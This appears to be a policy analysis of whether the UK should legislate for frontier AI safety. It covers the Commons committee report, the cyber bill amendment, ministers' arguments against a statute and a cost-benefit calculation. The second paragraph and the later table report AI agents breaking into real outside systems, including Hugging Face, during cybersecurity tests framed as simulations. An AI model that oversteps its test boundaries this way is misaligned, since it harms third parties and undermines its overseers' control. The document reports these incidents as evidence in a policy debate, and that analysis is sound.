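Labour won the election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers, but it did not name a bill. More than two years later, the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026.

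By then the risk had become much less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests that the models had been told were simulations. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the 2023 calculations did not include harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

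Ministers responded cautiously at first. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Commons committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese reported that at the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), because the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

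That argument is weak. A lawyer whom Breese quoted said the minister was overstating the law. The lawyer said developers can train on material they own or license, and those that infringe copyright risk a lawsuit from the owners but probably not prosecution. The lack of data centres is a better reason to think nobody will build such a system in Britain soon. Even so, a system built in California or China could still harm people in Britain.

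On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced further measures in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament: stronger cyber defences, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services. He told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. The Cabinet Office announced the measures to the public in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued jointly with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. In 2023, a department that wanted to encourage innovation had been responsible for the subject.

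A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and consultation and secondary legislation would follow. One critic, Smith (2026), wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

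Option 2 had ruled out new powers of this kind. But the amendment deals with AI only as a threat to cyber security and essential services, so a model that helped someone design a pathogen might fall outside its scope. Smith also objected that the government had introduced such wide powers at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine them. The complaint is fair because the bill could reach companies across the world.

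The AI Security Institute has grown into a technical body with more than 100 specialists, according to Narayan. At the assessment's cost per post, they would cost about £11.7m a year, almost as much as the department had expected the whole of Option 2 to cost the government in 2023. The true figure is probably higher, because AI specialists are expensive and the estimate excludes computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours.

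### The case for continuing without a statute

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, set out the government's position in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. He opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, because it could cause Britain to lose access to them. According to Constantin, he also argued that no country could pass an effective law alone, since much of the race was between the United States and China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Britain would continue to rely on oversight by sector, the approach the white paper had set out three and a half years earlier.

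According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that creating a regulator could end the Institute's early access to American models. Testers who see a model before release can warn its developer in time to fix it, so a law that ended this access could leave the country less safe.

The evidence on access is limited but useful. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, which has a binding AI law. If the law explained the whole difference, it would have affected about four in every hundred releases, a real loss but far from losing access altogether. The comparison may understate the risk to Britain, because the EU is a much larger market, which gives companies more reason to accept its rules. It may also overstate the risk, because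 the EU's law covers far more than safety testing of the most capable models.

Reynolds's point about acting alone is stronger. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself accepted that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the US and China, outside the UK's legal reach. Chinese companies increasingly publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This helps explain why ministers want an international agreement first. Breese reported that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, promised at the Labour conference to put AI "centre stage" during Britain's G20 presidency and then to develop a "new global code". Business Quarter reported that MPs were increasingly pressing for stronger oversight at home in the meantime.

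### The case for legislating

The Commons committee first argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Public authorities have no statutory right of access to models, receive no mandatory incident reports and cannot halt a deployment. Companies do not have to prove that a model is safe before they release it, or have their claims independently checked. Controls on the training and internal use of models are inadequate, as are safeguards for irreversible releases. The other gaps are the lack of any definition of acceptable risk, poor routes to compensation, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

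The 2023 argument for starting with light regulation was weakest on several of these gaps, such as the missing power to stop a release. The committee thought one law would not be enough and suggested combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, protection for people's digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wanted regulation to become more flexible, which addresses the old objection that statutory rules must be rigid.

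Constantin reported that Byrne answered the point about foreign developers by arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries regulate imported cars and medicines this way, and the approach could work for companies that sell access to their models, but it would do little about open-weight models that British users download free. It would address testing accidents like those of 2026 only indirectly, for example by requiring companies to show that they contain their models safely before selling them in the UK.

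Support for testing also comes from outside Parliament. In the week before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Her speech is compatible with the government's position, since a norm need not be a law. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds, went much further, saying that AI training should pause.

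If companies might withdraw early access because Parliament creates a regulator, the Institute's knowledge of frontier models depends on the companies' goodwill. Reynolds can treat this as a reason not to upset them, while Byrne's committee can use it to argue for making access a legal right.

### How the dispute fits the tests of 2024

The previous government set out the conditions under which it would consider binding measures on frontier developers. Those conditions do not bind the present government, but they are the clearest official account of what would justify a law.

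| Condition set in February 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are no longer adequate | Models have broken out of tests and into real systems |
| Ministers doubt that all relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively | The Institute still has early access, but no guarantee of keeping it |
| Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Ministers have sought new powers, for cyber security only |
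| Targeted measures would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition | Disputed |

The evidence for the first condition is strong, and the government's own amendment suggests that the third is at least partly met. Reynolds's objections mostly concern the fourth. He thinks a British law would do little to reduce the risk and might cause the country to lose access to the best models.

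The case for a testing law depends heavily on the size of that cost, as a rough calculation shows. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee put the possible gain from AI at up to £38bn of extra output a year. Suppose a testing law lost Britain a tenth of this, £3.8bn a year, because companies withheld their newest models. If each life is valued at £2m, the law would have to lower the yearly chance of a disaster that killed 100,000 people in the UK by 1.9 percentage points to cover the loss, which is a great deal to expect of one country's law. If companies only released a few models some weeks late and the loss were £38m, lowering that yearly chance by about 1 in 5,300 would be enough.
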